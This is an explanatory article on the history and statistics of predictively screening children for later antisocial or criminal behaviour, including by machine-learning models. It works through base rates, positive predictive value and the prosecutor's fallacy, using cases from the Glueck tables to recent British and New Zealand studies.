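# Predictive behavioural screening of children by AI and its base-rate problems

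## What behavioural screening of children is, and the terms needed to judge it

Predictive behavioural screening means scoring a whole population of children, most of whom have given no cause for concern, to pick out a few who may later become antisocial, violent or criminal. Suppose a small school district has 200 ten-year-olds. A machine-learning model has learned from the records of older children which patterns of absence, poor marks and classroom trouble tended to come before an arrest for violence. The district uses the model to score all 200 children and flags the 25 who score above a chosen threshold.

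Suppose the district tests the flags by keeping them on file, without acting on them, and counting arrests eight years later. By then, police have arrested ten of the 200 children for a violent offence, including six of the 25 who were flagged.

| | Later arrested | Not arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The usual measures come from this table, except for the AUC, which needs the scores themselves.

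- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the population that has the outcome: 10 of 200, or 5%.
- Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of children without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged: 171 of 190, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome whom the model flags anyway: 19 of 190, or 10%.
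- Positive predictive value (PPV), which machine-learning papers call precision, is the share of flagged children who do have the outcome: 6 of 25, or 24%.
- The threshold is the score above which a child gets a flag, and lowering it far enough to flag 50 children might catch 8 of the 10 instead of 6, at the price of 42 false positives instead of 19.
- The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a random child with the outcome above a random child without it: the district has 10 × 190 = 1,900 such pairs, and if the model orders 1,520 of them correctly the AUC is 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

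Readers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the district, the false positive rate is 10%, but 19 of the 25 flags are wrong, because the 10% applies to the 190 children who never come to police notice for violence, a much larger group than the 10 who do. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, also misleads. The model is right about 177 of the 200 children, or 88.5%. A district that flagged nobody would be right about 190 of them, or 95%, but would identify none of those 10.

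Assessment, unlike screening, judges the risk or needs of a child whom somebody has already referred, reported or arrested. That earlier selection can raise the base rate. Wedge (1978), in *A Review of the Literature on the Early Identification of Delinquent-Prone Children*, written for the California Youth Authority, describes a study of 9,945 Philadelphia boys in which 35% had at least one arrest by the age of 18, and 627 had committed five or more recorded offences. Those 627 are about 6% of all the boys but about 18% of those arrested, so the base rate of repeat offending is three times as high after a first arrest as before it. A higher base rate makes flags much more accurate. One delinquency index that Wedge describes was correct for about 87% of the girls it flagged when half the group were delinquent, and for about 26% when one in twenty was.

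People now predict children's behaviour in four settings. Clinical researchers train models on questionnaires, interviews and sometimes brain scans to forecast conduct problems, meaning persistent aggression, rule-breaking or defiance. Governments link records from schools, health services, social care and police, and the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) raises the possibility of doing this in England. Youth justice and child protection agencies score children who have already come to their notice, which is mostly assessment rather than screening. Schools buy software that monitors what pupils type and search for online for signs of violence or self-harm.

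### The Glueck tables

The idea is much older than the software. In 1950 Sheldon Glueck, a Harvard law professor, and Eleanor Glueck, a Harvard criminologist, published *Unraveling Juvenile Delinquency*, which compared 500 delinquent boys, nearly all from institutions, with 500 Boston schoolboys who had no official record. From about 400 variables they chose five, all about the family: the father's discipline, the mother's supervision, the father's affection, the mother's affection, and how well the family held together.

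A boy's score was the sum of five figures. Among boys whose supervision by the mother counted as "unsuitable", 83.2% were delinquent, so unsuitable supervision added 83.2 points. Suitable supervision added 9.9. Scores could range from about 117 to 415, and a score of 250 or more marked the boy as a potential delinquent. A boy who scored 300 or more supposedly had an 89.2% chance of becoming delinquent.

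That last number was an artefact of the sample. Half the boys were delinquent because the Gluecks had chosen them that way, and no ordinary first-grade class has that proportion. The table was also meant for six-year-olds, but the boys were between 11 and 17 when the Gluecks studied them, so it was unclear whether the family conditions came before the delinquency. Voss (1963), in *The Predictive Efficiency of the Glueck Social Prediction Table*, quotes an early reviewer, Burgess, who pointed out that a father's erratic discipline might be a response to years of trouble with the boy.

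Only a forward-looking trial could settle whether the Gluecks' table predicted delinquency, and the New York City Youth Board began one in 1952. Its staff rated boys of about six who were starting at two schools in high-delinquency parts of the Bronx. The table flagged 71 of the first 223 boys, nearly a third. It flagged 38% of the black boys, 29% of the Puerto Rican boys and 18% of the white boys. The Gluecks' sample had included no black boys. Raters had, among other things, assumed that a one-parent home could not earn the best mark for cohesiveness, and they disagreed about parental affection. After five years, the Board began trying shorter tables of two or three factors, which cut the number of flagged boys to 37.

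In January 1960 the mayor made the results public, and The Harvard Crimson reported that the table had proven "almost 100 per cent accurate". The counts that Sheldon Glueck published that year, which Voss set out in a two-by-two table, were these:

| | Delinquent by 1960 | Not delinquent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (shortened tables) | 13 | 24 | 37 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 176 | 186 |
| Total | 23 | 200 | 223 |

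Glueck stressed that 94.6% of the unflagged boys had stayed out of trouble, but so had 89.7% of all the boys. The PPV was 35% and the sensitivity 57%. The tables made 34 errors, while predicting that no boy would become delinquent would have produced 23. The boys were only 12 or 13 at the time, and in figures released in 1961 the shortened tables made 28 errors, against 30 for predicting no delinquency. Voss also worked out how the original five-factor table would have done, which meant guessing how it had rated 11 black boys who became delinquent although the shortened tables had not flagged them. The five-factor table correctly flagged 24 of the 30 delinquents and wrongly flagged 46 other boys, about two-thirds of everyone it flagged.

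The final results look far better. According to Wedge, 28 of the 33 boys whom the latest version of the table rated as likely delinquents had become delinquent by their seventeenth birthdays, a PPV of 85%, against 7 of the 243 rated unlikely. Another 25 boys were given an even chance, and 9 of them became delinquent. These figures can't be taken at face value, because the Board changed the table several times while the boys were growing up. Its stated reasons were respectable: raters disagreed, and the table flagged a share of boys well above the local delinquency rate. But the changes fitted the table to this particular group of boys. Kahn, a critic writing in 1965, objected that the rules of a test may not change while it is running, and also found no evidence that the trial had helped any of the boys it identified. Voss had already said that a revised table has to be shown to work on new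 children.

### Hutschnecker's proposal and the French dispute

In 1970 Arnold Hutschnecker, a New York doctor who had treated Richard Nixon, wrote a confidential report on crime prevention for the Nixon White House. TIME's *American Notes* described the plan as mass psychological testing of every American child between six and eight, with "corrective treatment" for those who showed delinquent tendencies. Other press accounts gave the ages as seven and eight and added that the most serious juvenile offenders would go to camps. The word "camps" did a great deal of damage. According to The New York Times' *Arnold Hutschnecker, Therapist to Nixon, Dies at 102* (2001), he complained in 1988 of "malevolent distortion" and said he had been thinking of the children's summer camp where he worked as a doctor in 1936. In the passage quoted in the obituary, he defends the camps but does not retract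 the testing proposal. No national programme followed. Hutschnecker's scheme had much less support than the Gluecks' table, which at least had weights and a trial, and it is remembered mainly as a scandal.

The French dispute went deeper, because the proposal came from a respected scientific body and its opponents included many of the clinicians who would have had to carry it out. In September 2005 Inserm, France's national institute for medical research, published *Trouble des conduites chez l’enfant et l’adolescent*, a review of conduct disorder, the psychiatric diagnosis for the more serious and persistent conduct problems. The review drew on more than 1,000 articles and documents and answered questions from the health insurance fund for the self-employed. According to a written question to the health minister from Nesme (2005), a member of the National Assembly, the experts recommended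 systematic medical screening of every child from the age of 36 months, with risk factors recorded in the child's health booklet.

In its press kit, Inserm called conduct disorder a risk factor for delinquency on which doctors could act, and warned against confusing it with delinquency itself, a legal notion that depends on police and court practice. But the same document listed repeated disobedience and anger in small children alongside assault and theft in adolescents, and the government was addressing crime at the time. Introducing an interview with Christine Bellas Cabane, one of the campaign's founders, Larouche (2007) wrote that the report led to a bill on preventing delinquency.

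Child psychiatrists, psychologists and public health doctors launched a petition, "Pas de zéro de conduite pour les enfants de trois ans" (roughly, "no zero for conduct for three-year-olds"), which had more than 100,000 signatures by March 2006. They objected to the choice of experts and to a vague definition of the disorder. They feared that a medical note made at age three would stigmatise a child for life and could end up being used by the courts. Inserm's director general, Christian Bréchot, replied in *Le Monde*. Café pédagogique reported that he was shocked by the accusation of political use and attributed part of the quarrel to the old rivalry between cognitive-behavioural and psychoanalytic schools. French clinicians were themselves divided. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Antoine Guedeney : ne pas nier les troubles du comportement*, Guedeney regretted what he saw as a very French refusal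 to believe that small children can have mental disorders other than troubled relationships.

The petitioners referred the matter to the national ethics committee, the CCNE, which issued its opinion on 11 January 2007. *Problèmes éthiques posés par des démarches de prédiction* found that the report confused risk factors with causes and gave too little weight to the child's surroundings. The committee doubted that a three-year-old's tantrums could predict rape or armed robbery ten or fifteen years later. It warned of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which screening would lock children into a future that most of them would otherwise not have had. It distinguished prevention, which it wanted much more of, from prediction, which it said must be ruled out given the state of knowledge at the time.

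Part of the committee's opinion concerns the evidence, and better evidence could in principle answer it. But the committee also rejected any medicine that serves to protect society from a child more than to protect the child, and a higher AUC would not answer that objection. Inserm changed its procedure to give its own ethics committee a say in the choice of experts.

### The case for screening

The main reason to consider early screening is still that help may work better before a pattern of behaviour has set. Carl Jesness, a California researcher, argued in 1971 that early intervention offers a better chance of changing behaviour at lower cost. The argument is stronger because offending is concentrated. The 627 repeat offenders in the Philadelphia cohort accounted for 52% of its recorded offences. If a service could identify such boys at eight and help them, they and their potential victims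 would benefit considerably. Waiting can also leave difficulties unnoticed. *Predictive validity of preschool screening tools for language and behavioural difficulties* (Sim, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which 60% of young people with developmental or mental health difficulties went undetected until they started school.

Some of the figures that advocates use are weaker evidence than they seem. The Ministry of Justice notes that 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. This figure comes from tracing known offenders back to childhood, as did most of the early "validations" of the Glueck table. Anyone planning to act on cautions needs the PPV of a childhood caution, which is the proportion of cautioned children who go on to become prolific offenders, and the 80% figure doesn't provide it.

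The available tools are also weaker than the argument requires. Sim and colleagues found eleven studies that had screened ordinary groups of children aged two to six and then followed them up. The best tool for behaviour alone was the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire at age four, with a sensitivity of 31%, a specificity of 93% and a PPV of 52%. It missed about two-thirds of the children who later had difficulties, and nearly half of those it flagged did not have them. Those figures imply that roughly one child in five in the sample had the outcome, well above the 5 to 9% that the same review gives for preschool behaviour problems in three European community samples. Sim and colleagues still favour building screening into routine child health checks, mainly because the results for language were better. For behaviour, the case depends heavily on what follows a flag, because being wrong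 about half the flagged children is tolerable if their families are offered parenting support they can decline, but not if they get a police visit.

The other argument for screening is that adults already do it. Teachers form views about which children will end up in trouble, and they act on those views without writing them down or checking them later. Wedge describes two studies in which researchers did check. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which made its predictions in Massachusetts in 1937 and 1938, teachers showed some skill. Their forecasts correlated 0.48 with the boys' outcomes nearly 20 years later, about as well as those of a committee of a psychiatrist and two prison administrators. But of the 305 boys listed in the study as future delinquents, 191 never became delinquent, and a later critic, Toby, found that boys from slum neighbourhoods were far more likely to be on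 the list than boys from good ones. In the other study, which began in Minnesota in 1947, teachers tended to name poorer children and those with low marks. Of the children they predicted would become delinquent, 54% of those from professional families did, compared with only 30% of the farm boys.

Children are still judged even if no one builds a model. A model trained on school and police records may well absorb the prejudices of the teachers and police officers who wrote them. Its advantage is that it applies the same rule to every child and produces a list of scores that an outsider can compare with what later happened, as Voss did with the Gluecks' table.

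## What the models try to predict, and how often it lasts into adulthood

A child's score can be checked only against a record of what happened later. No complete record of a child's behaviour exists, so researchers and agencies use proxy outcomes, such as a diagnosis, a questionnaire score or an arrest. A proxy outcome is a recorded event that stands in for the behaviour or harm of interest. The choice of proxy matters because the model learns to predict the recorded event rather than the behaviour itself.

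### Conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder

Clinical studies mostly try to predict two diagnoses, conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder. Conduct disorder is a persistent pattern of behaviour that violates other people's basic rights or the major rules for the child's age. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists 15 such behaviours, including cruelty, fire-setting, lying and truancy. A child must have shown at least three in the past year, with at least one in the past six months, and the behaviour must seriously impair life at home, at school or with friends. Oppositional defiant disorder is usually milder. It requires at least four of eight signs, such as often losing one's temper, arguing with adults or being spiteful, over six months.

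A rule of "any three" puts very different children in one category. A twelve-year-old who often plays truant, lies to get out of chores and stays out at night against the parents' wishes has enough behaviours to qualify, and so does one who has robbed someone, used a knife and tortured a cat. A model that predicts "conduct disorder" treats the two as the same outcome.

Conduct disorder is uncommon in the general population. WHO's *Mental health of adolescents* (2025) puts it at 3.3% of 10- to 14-year-olds and 1.8% of 15- to 19-year-olds. *The global burden of mental and substance use disorders* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same international dataset and estimates 2.7% for ages 10 to 19 (3.5% of boys and 2.0% of girls). The rate may be lower in Europe. *The prevalence of conduct disorders among young people in Europe* (Sacco, Camilleri and Umla-Runge, 2021) pooled recent studies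 of ages 5 to 18 and found a rate of 1.5%. *A Systematic Review of Multiple Family Factors Associated with Oppositional Defiant Disorder* reports estimates for that disorder from 1% to 11%, with an average of about 3 to 4%.

Conduct disorder is far more common among children already known to the authorities. The meta-analysis *The Prevalence of Mental Disorders Among Children and Adolescents* found it in 20% of children in the child welfare system. *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta-regression Analysis* found it in about 62% of boys and 59% of girls in juvenile detention.

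A proper diagnosis takes an interview, often with more than one informant. Questionnaires are cheaper, but they can find several times as many cases. Murray, Anselmi and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemiology of childhood conduct problems in Brazil*, compared the two methods across Brazilian studies. Four studies that used a diagnostic interview found one or other disorder in 4.1% of children on average. Fourteen that used screening questionnaires found conduct problems in 20.8% on average, with results ranging from 6.5% to 48.8%. Much of that spread came from how studies counted cases. Those that required the behaviour to cause real difficulty in the child's life averaged 8.8%, while those that counted symptoms alone averaged 27.6%. Parents also reported far more problems than teachers or the children themselves.

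Machine-learning studies often define the outcome by a questionnaire score. Berluti, Amormino and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning prediction of conduct problems in children*, used data on 3,517 American children aged nine or ten at the start. A child had "conduct problems" if a parent's answers to the Child Behavior Checklist gave a score of 65 or more on either of two scales. The checklist's makers set that cut-off at roughly the 93rd percentile of an ordinary sample, so the base rate is partly a product of the cut-off. About 7% of the children reached it at the start and about 6% three years later. Berluti and colleagues call these children diagnosed in their tables, although the label did not require a clinician's assessment. They also describe the conduct problems as "persistent" in the abstract, but the label for each year records only that year's score. They acknowledge that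 the model does not predict whether an individual child's problems will last or newly appear.

A different adult would have produced different labels. *Cross-Informant Agreement on the Child Behavior Checklist for Youths*, a meta-analysis of 169 studies, found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35 between parents' and teachers' ratings of the same child, and 0.33 to 0.40 between parents' ratings and the young person's own. Even at 0.35, the parent's score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the teacher's. Both adults may be right, since some children behave well at school and badly at home, and an exhausted parent may notice defiance that a teacher with thirty pupils misses. But a model trained on parents' answers will pick out a different set of children from one trained on teachers' answers, and there is no way to tell from the data which set is right.

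### Callous-unemotional traits

Callous-unemotional traits are low empathy, low guilt and shallow emotion. Psychologists often describe them as the childhood counterpart of part of adult psychopathy. They entered the official diagnostic manuals only recently. In *Some critical considerations in applying the construct of psychopathy*, Frick (2022) explains that DSM-5 added a label, "with limited prosocial emotions", which a clinician can attach to a diagnosis of conduct disorder. The label requires two of four indicators for at least a year, in more than one relationship and setting. The indicators are lack of remorse or guilt, callous lack of empathy, little effort in important activities, and shallow or restricted emotion. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, adds a fifth, reduced sensitivity to punishment, and also allows the label for oppositional defiant disorder.

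Researchers usually use the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, a questionnaire of 24 statements. Some statements describe indifference, for instance to getting into trouble, while others describe concern for people's feelings and are scored in reverse. The person filling it in rates each statement from 0 ("not at all true") to 3 ("definitely true"), and the sum is the child's score. The questionnaire has versions for parents, teachers and the child.

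These versions agree poorly because an adult can see a child hit someone but has to infer whether the child felt guilty about it. In *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a study of young children, mothers' and teachers' ratings correlated 0.50 on aggression but only 0.24 to 0.27 on scales of callous, uncaring and unemotional traits. *Callous–Unemotional Traits among Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* compared parents' and adolescents' answers to the Inventory in 536 families and also found poor agreement on callousness in every group. The autistic adolescents and those with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) scored higher on callousness and lack of caring than the comparison group, whether parents or adolescents did the rating. A school that screened with this questionnaire might therefore flag many children who have difficulty reading or showing emotion but no particular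 inclination to hurt anyone.

### Recorded offending

Police and court records seem more reliable than questionnaires, and governments already hold them, but they leave out assaults that nobody reported. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* (Suh, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) used these records for 679 young people in England, aged 11 to 17, whom services had referred to a trial of family therapy for moderate to severe antisocial behaviour. The outcome was any offence in official records within 18 months, and 292 of the young people (43%) had one. This measure counts shoplifting and stabbing alike.

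Before a child has a police caution on file, someone has to notice the behaviour and call the police, an officer has to identify the child, and the police have to choose a formal caution over speaking to the parents. Similarly, a child is suspended only if a teacher reports the incident and the head chooses that punishment. Any of these people may treat two children differently for the same conduct.

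Suppose that 1,000 boys live in each of two districts and that 200 in each commit an offence this year. Police patrol the first district heavily and record half of its offenders, but they record only a fifth of those in the second. The files therefore list 100 offenders in the first district and 40 in the second. A model trained on them will learn that a boy from the first is two and a half times as likely to offend, although the true rates are equal. Testing the model on next year's files won't reveal the mistake, because those files come from the same patrols, and district will still appear to be a useful predictor. If the model flags one of the 160 unrecorded offenders in the second district, the test will count him as a false positive.

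The same thing happens if one school suspends pupils for swearing and another keeps them in at lunch, or if officers caution black children for things that get white children a warning. Developers sometimes respond by removing ethnicity from the model's inputs, but this does not correct the label. The model is still trained to predict whom the police cautioned, and it can use an address or a school as a proxy for ethnicity.

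Researchers can measure offending without relying on police records by asking young people what they have done. McMahon, Witkiewitz and Kotler (2010), in *Predictive validity of callous-unemotional traits measured in early adolescence*, collected both self-reported delinquency and arrest records for a sample of 754. Teenagers forget, boast and conceal, but these errors differ from those in arrest records, so a risk factor that predicts both measures deserves more trust than one that predicts arrests alone. Governments that link administrative records seldom have a second measure to check them against.

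### From antisocial child to antisocial adult

Even a perfect label would describe a child, and much of the interest in screening is about adults. The classic evidence comes from Lee Robins, an American sociologist who traced more than 500 former patients of a St Louis child guidance clinic about thirty years after their visits. Robins found that nearly all antisocial adults had been antisocial children, but most antisocial children did not become antisocial adults. Murray and colleagues describe the later literature similarly, writing that most antisocial adults had conduct disorder as children and that the disorder raises the probability of adult antisocial behaviour.

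An invented example shows how both halves of Robins's finding can be true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 children have serious conduct problems, and that 36 of them become antisocial adults while the other 64 grow out of it. Suppose also that 4 of the remaining 900 children become antisocial adults. Then 90% of the 40 antisocial adults had serious conduct problems as children, but only 36% of the children with those problems became antisocial adults. Conduct problems are still a large risk factor in this example, because fewer than 0.5% of the other children became antisocial adults. The Ministry of Justice's 80% figure for prolific offenders is, like the 90% here, a percentage of the adults.

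In 1993 the psychologist Terrie Moffitt distinguished two kinds of offending to explain why some young people stop and others don't. In Moffitt's account, life-course-persistent offending starts early, when a difficult small child grows up in a high-risk home or neighbourhood that worsens the difficulties, and it continues into adult life. Adolescence-limited offending starts around puberty in children with no such history and fades as they take on adult roles. At fifteen, both groups may behave in much the same way, so their behaviour at that age isn't enough to tell them apart. The age at which the behaviour began should distinguish them better, and DSM-5 similarly separates conduct disorder that starts before the age of ten from conduct disorder that starts later.

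Early onset does not reliably lead to persistence, so a screen that finds difficult eight-year-olds has not necessarily found future offenders. In 2008 Candice Odgers, Moffitt and colleagues analysed the Dunedin study, which has followed about 1,000 New Zealanders since birth. They grouped its members by their antisocial behaviour from childhood onwards and followed them to the age of 32. About 10% of the boys were on the persistent path, and about 20% had started in adolescence. Roughly 24% had shown conduct problems as children and then largely stopped, which means that about seven in ten of the boys whose trouble began early were not on the persistent path. The theory also needed some correction for those who had started in adolescence, because they still had more difficulties at 32 than people who had never been in trouble, though fewer than the persistent group.

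A model can thus measure a child's current behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the adult. If a model identified every Dunedin boy with early conduct problems and nobody else, and those results were used to forecast persistent offending, the forecast would be wrong for most of the boys it flagged. More data on the same eight-year-olds might help somewhat, but the outcome also depends partly on events that happen after the prediction, such as a change of school, a parent who stops drinking, or a first job.

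Recorded offending can decline quite fast even among teenagers with serious problems. In the English sample that Suh and colleagues studied, 182 of the 679 teenagers had a recorded offence in the first six months, 159 in the second six months and 120 in the third, a fall from 27% to 18%. Some of this fall is probably due to timing, since services tend to refer young people when their problems are at their worst. Some may reflect the help they received, although the trial found no lasting advantage for the intensive therapy over the usual services. A model that used the rate in the first six months to predict the rate in the third would have predicted too much offending.

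### Whether callousness lasts, and what it is good for

Researchers looking for a better sign of persistence have often turned to callous-unemotional traits, which they expect to change less than behaviour because they see them as part of personality. *The Role of Callous-Unemotional Traits on Adolescent Positive and Negative Emotional Reactivity* cites correlations between earlier and later scores ranging from 0.27 to 0.84. Some of the apparent stability may come from the rater rather than the child. *Clinical Characteristics of Preschool Children with Oppositional Defiant Disorder and Callous-Unemotional Traits* reports that earlier preschool studies using parent ratings found an average stability of 0.59 over six months to two years. Its own ratings came from teachers, usually a different one each time, and showed low to moderate stability between the ages of three and five.

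Critics of the idea of juvenile psychopathy argue that thrill-seeking, irresponsibility and self-absorption are common at fifteen, and that a questionnaire modelled on adult psychopaths may count them as symptoms of something permanent. Lynam, Charnigo, Moffitt and colleagues (2009) tested whether psychopathy scores fluctuate with age, as this objection implies. They found the scores fairly stable, with little change in the average level, and concluded that the concern "may be overstated".

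That result covers childhood and adolescence, but for screening it matters what happens afterwards. *Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents* (Hachtel, Jenkel and colleagues, 2025) followed 143 people who had lived in Swiss welfare and youth justice institutions. They answered the same questionnaire at about 15 and again at about 25. About a third had total psychopathy scores that fell by more than measurement error could explain, and about a fifth had a fall that large on the callous-unemotional scale. Fewer than one in ten rose by that much on any scale. Callous-unemotional scores at the two ages correlated at about 0.39, so the teenage score accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in the adult one.

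Many of the other four-fifths never scored high, so this result does not show that the whole group stayed callous. The scale is also so imprecise that Hachtel and colleagues counted a change only when a person's score moved by more than a standard deviation. The loss of participants is a bigger worry, because the people from the original 592 whom researchers can no longer reach at 25 may well be the ones who have done worst. The figures therefore probably make the traits look somewhat more changeable than they are. Even so, *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits*, a review that favours early treatment, accepts that most children who score high early in life do not develop psychopathy.

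Callous-unemotional traits improve the prediction of some outcomes beyond what conduct problems alone can predict. Frick cites studies in which the traits predicted severe and premeditated violence, bullying and antisocial personality disorder even after researchers controlled for the severity of the child's conduct problems and for impulsiveness. The finding on antisocial personality disorder comes from McMahon and colleagues. For ordinary conduct problems in ordinary groups of children, however, the traits are only a modest predictor, and impulsiveness is a better one. A school that wanted to forecast general misbehaviour would therefore gain little from asking which pupils lack remorse.

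The better argument for measuring these traits is that they can guide treatment. Children with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional scores tend to react weakly to other people's distress, while those with low scores often react more strongly than usual. The high scorers also respond less to punishment. In their families, a lack of parental warmth is more closely associated with the conduct problems than harsh discipline is. Frick reports that therapists have therefore adapted parenting programmes to put more emphasis on reward and affection and less on penalties. This use requires only a reasonable measurement of the child's current traits, whether or not the child becomes a psychopath as an adult.

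Frick is a leading advocate of measuring these traits but has serious reservations about calling them psychopathy. Researchers disagree on what defines psychopathy even in adults. Some count antisocial behaviour as part of it, and others as a possible result. Several questionnaires for children include impulsiveness in the total score, and in one study that component correlated 0.80 with symptoms of ADHD. A high "psychopathy" score may therefore mean little more than that a child is restless and acts without thinking. The word also carries much more stigma than most diagnoses. A therapist choosing between rewards and penalties doesn't need the label and can measure callousness separately. The score is much riskier in a file that follows a child from school to school, because a later reader may mistake it for a forecast.

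## Why most alarms can be false when the outcome is rare

How reliable a model's flags are depends heavily on how common the predicted outcome is. In the school district with 200 ten-year-olds, a false positive rate of 10% meant that 19 of the 25 flags were wrong. The same arithmetic applies to any screening programme, and if the error rates stay the same, a larger share of the flags will be wrong when the outcome is rarer.

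Pick a child at random from the population. The probability that this child has the outcome and gets a flag is sensitivity × base rate. The probability that the child does not have the outcome and gets a flag anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Every flag falls into one of these two groups, so the share of flags that are correct is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

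This follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a government screens 100,000 children for an outcome with a base rate of 3%, which is close to the usual estimates for conduct disorder in young adolescents. Suppose also that its model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The model flags 2,700 of the 3,000 children with the outcome. It also flags 10% of the 97,000 without it, or 9,700. Only 2,700 of the 12,400 flagged children have the outcome, a PPV of about 22%.

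The next table keeps the same model and the same 100,000 children and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | 69% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 9,700 | 22% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

As the outcome becomes rarer, the number of correct flags falls almost to zero. The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly all the children in every row but the top one don't have the outcome.

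The theorem can also be written in terms of odds. The model flags 90% of children with the outcome and 10% of those without it, so a flag multiplies a child's odds of having the outcome by nine. At a base rate of 3%, the odds rise from 3:97 to 27:97. The flag provides a lot of information about a child, but a flagged child is still much more likely than not to be a false positive.

### What a reliable flag requires

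Meehl and Rosen (1955) brought this argument into psychological testing in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. They added that most published tests were difficult or impossible to judge this way because base rates were "virtually never reported".

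A model meets their standard, making fewer errors than a policy of flagging nobody, only if more than half its flags are correct. Flagging nobody makes one error for each child with the outcome. A model removes one of those errors with each correct flag and adds one with each false flag. In the 3% example, flagging nobody produces 3,000 errors, while the model produces 10,000 (300 missed children and 9,700 false positives). The Gluecks' shortened tables failed in the same way in 1960, with 34 errors compared with 23 for flagging nobody.

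At a base rate of 1%, a model with 90% sensitivity correctly flags 0.9% of all children. To reach a PPV of 50%, it can wrongly flag no more than another 0.9%. Those false positives come from the 99% of children without the outcome, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.91%, which means a specificity of at least about 99.1%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would only lower the required specificity to about 99.0%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the model with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

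Another way to get reliable flags is to raise the threshold until only the most extreme scores count, but the model then misses most of the children who have the outcome. Suppose that a model has an AUC of 0.8, and that the scores of children with and without the outcome follow two bell curves of the same width. The base rate is again 3%. If the government sets the threshold to catch 60% of the cases, the model flags about 18,700 of the 100,000 children, of whom about 1,800, or just under 10%, have the outcome. If the government instead requires a PPV of 50%, the model flags about 133 children, of whom 67 have the outcome, and misses the other 2,933 cases. Anyone who builds such a model, including the researchers who have linked government records in New South Wales, has to choose a threshold somewhere between these two.

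A recent British model shows the same trade with real children. Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, used the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), which recruited pregnant women in south-west England in the early 1990s. Their model draws on eight facts from pregnancy and birth:

- the mother's history of mental illness;
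- whether she had been pregnant before;
- physical illnesses and complications in the pregnancy;
- adversity during it, such as money or relationship trouble;
- smoking;
- drinking;
- the family's social position;
- the baby's sex.

The outcome was a score of 17 or more out of 40 on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which the mother filled in when the child was seven. This covers emotional as well as behavioural difficulties, so it is a broader target than conduct problems. Of 6,021 children, 304 (5%) reached it. The AUC was 0.66. Butler and colleagues had fixed three thresholds in advance:

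| Predicted risk needed for a flag | Children flagged | Correct | False | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 750 | 94 | 656 | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 15% | 142 | 26 | 116 | 18.3% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 8 | 2 | 6 | 25.0% | 0.7% |

Even at the strictest setting, which finds two of the 304 children, three out of four alarms are false. Butler and colleagues report that the model "accurately predicted" the mental health of 85.6% of the children, the figure for the 8% threshold. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 95% of them, so Meehl and Rosen's complaint still applies.

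### Percentages that run backwards

Much of the public case for early prediction rests on the proportion of antisocial adults who were antisocial as children, but the accuracy of an alarm depends on the proportion of antisocial children who become antisocial adults. Robins's findings showed that nearly all antisocial adults may have been antisocial children even though most antisocial children grow out of it. Confusing the two proportions is the inverted-probability error, a version of which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

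Readers can easily make this error with the Ministry of Justice's figure that 80% of prolific adult offenders had a childhood caution or conviction. *Prolific Offenders* (2019), an official statistical paper, gives the earlier version of the figure, 79%, and defines a prolific adult offender as one with at least 16 offences. People who start young are more likely to meet this definition, because someone who begins at 13 has more years to reach 16 offences than someone who begins at 25.

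By Bayes' theorem, the share of people with a childhood caution or conviction who became prolific adult offenders is 79% of the number of prolific adult offenders, divided by the number of people with a childhood caution or conviction. The Ministry has published most of the data needed. *Prolific Offenders* (2017) counts 211,945 adult prolific offenders among people whose last caution or conviction fell between 2000 and 2016. If 79% of them started as children, that is about 167,000 people. The same paper counts two other groups who had a record as children, about 648,000 non-prolific people whose last sanction came at ages 10 to 17 and another 161,000 people classed as prolific juveniles. On those counts, about 17% of the people with a childhood caution or conviction had become prolific adult offenders by 2016.

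The 17% figure is rough. The totals in the 2017 paper do not quite agree, and some of the teenagers in it were still young enough to go on to a long criminal career. But the figure is too high, because the calculation leaves out everyone who had a caution at 15 and then one or two minor convictions as an adult, and everyone whose last sanction came before 2000. A childhood caution raises the odds of prolific offending considerably, but most cautioned children still do not go on to the prolific offending that the Ministry wants to prevent, and the 80% figure does not show this.

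A finding from the Dunedin cohort in New Zealand is easy to misread in the same way. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2016), in *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population*, linked the cohort's records to national databases and measured eight kinds of burden on society by the age of 38, including welfare benefits, hospital nights, smoking and criminal convictions. For each kind, they identified the fifth of the cohort with the highest burden. The 207 people who were in the top fifth for three or more kinds made up 22% of the 940 in the analysis and had 81% of the cohort's criminal convictions.

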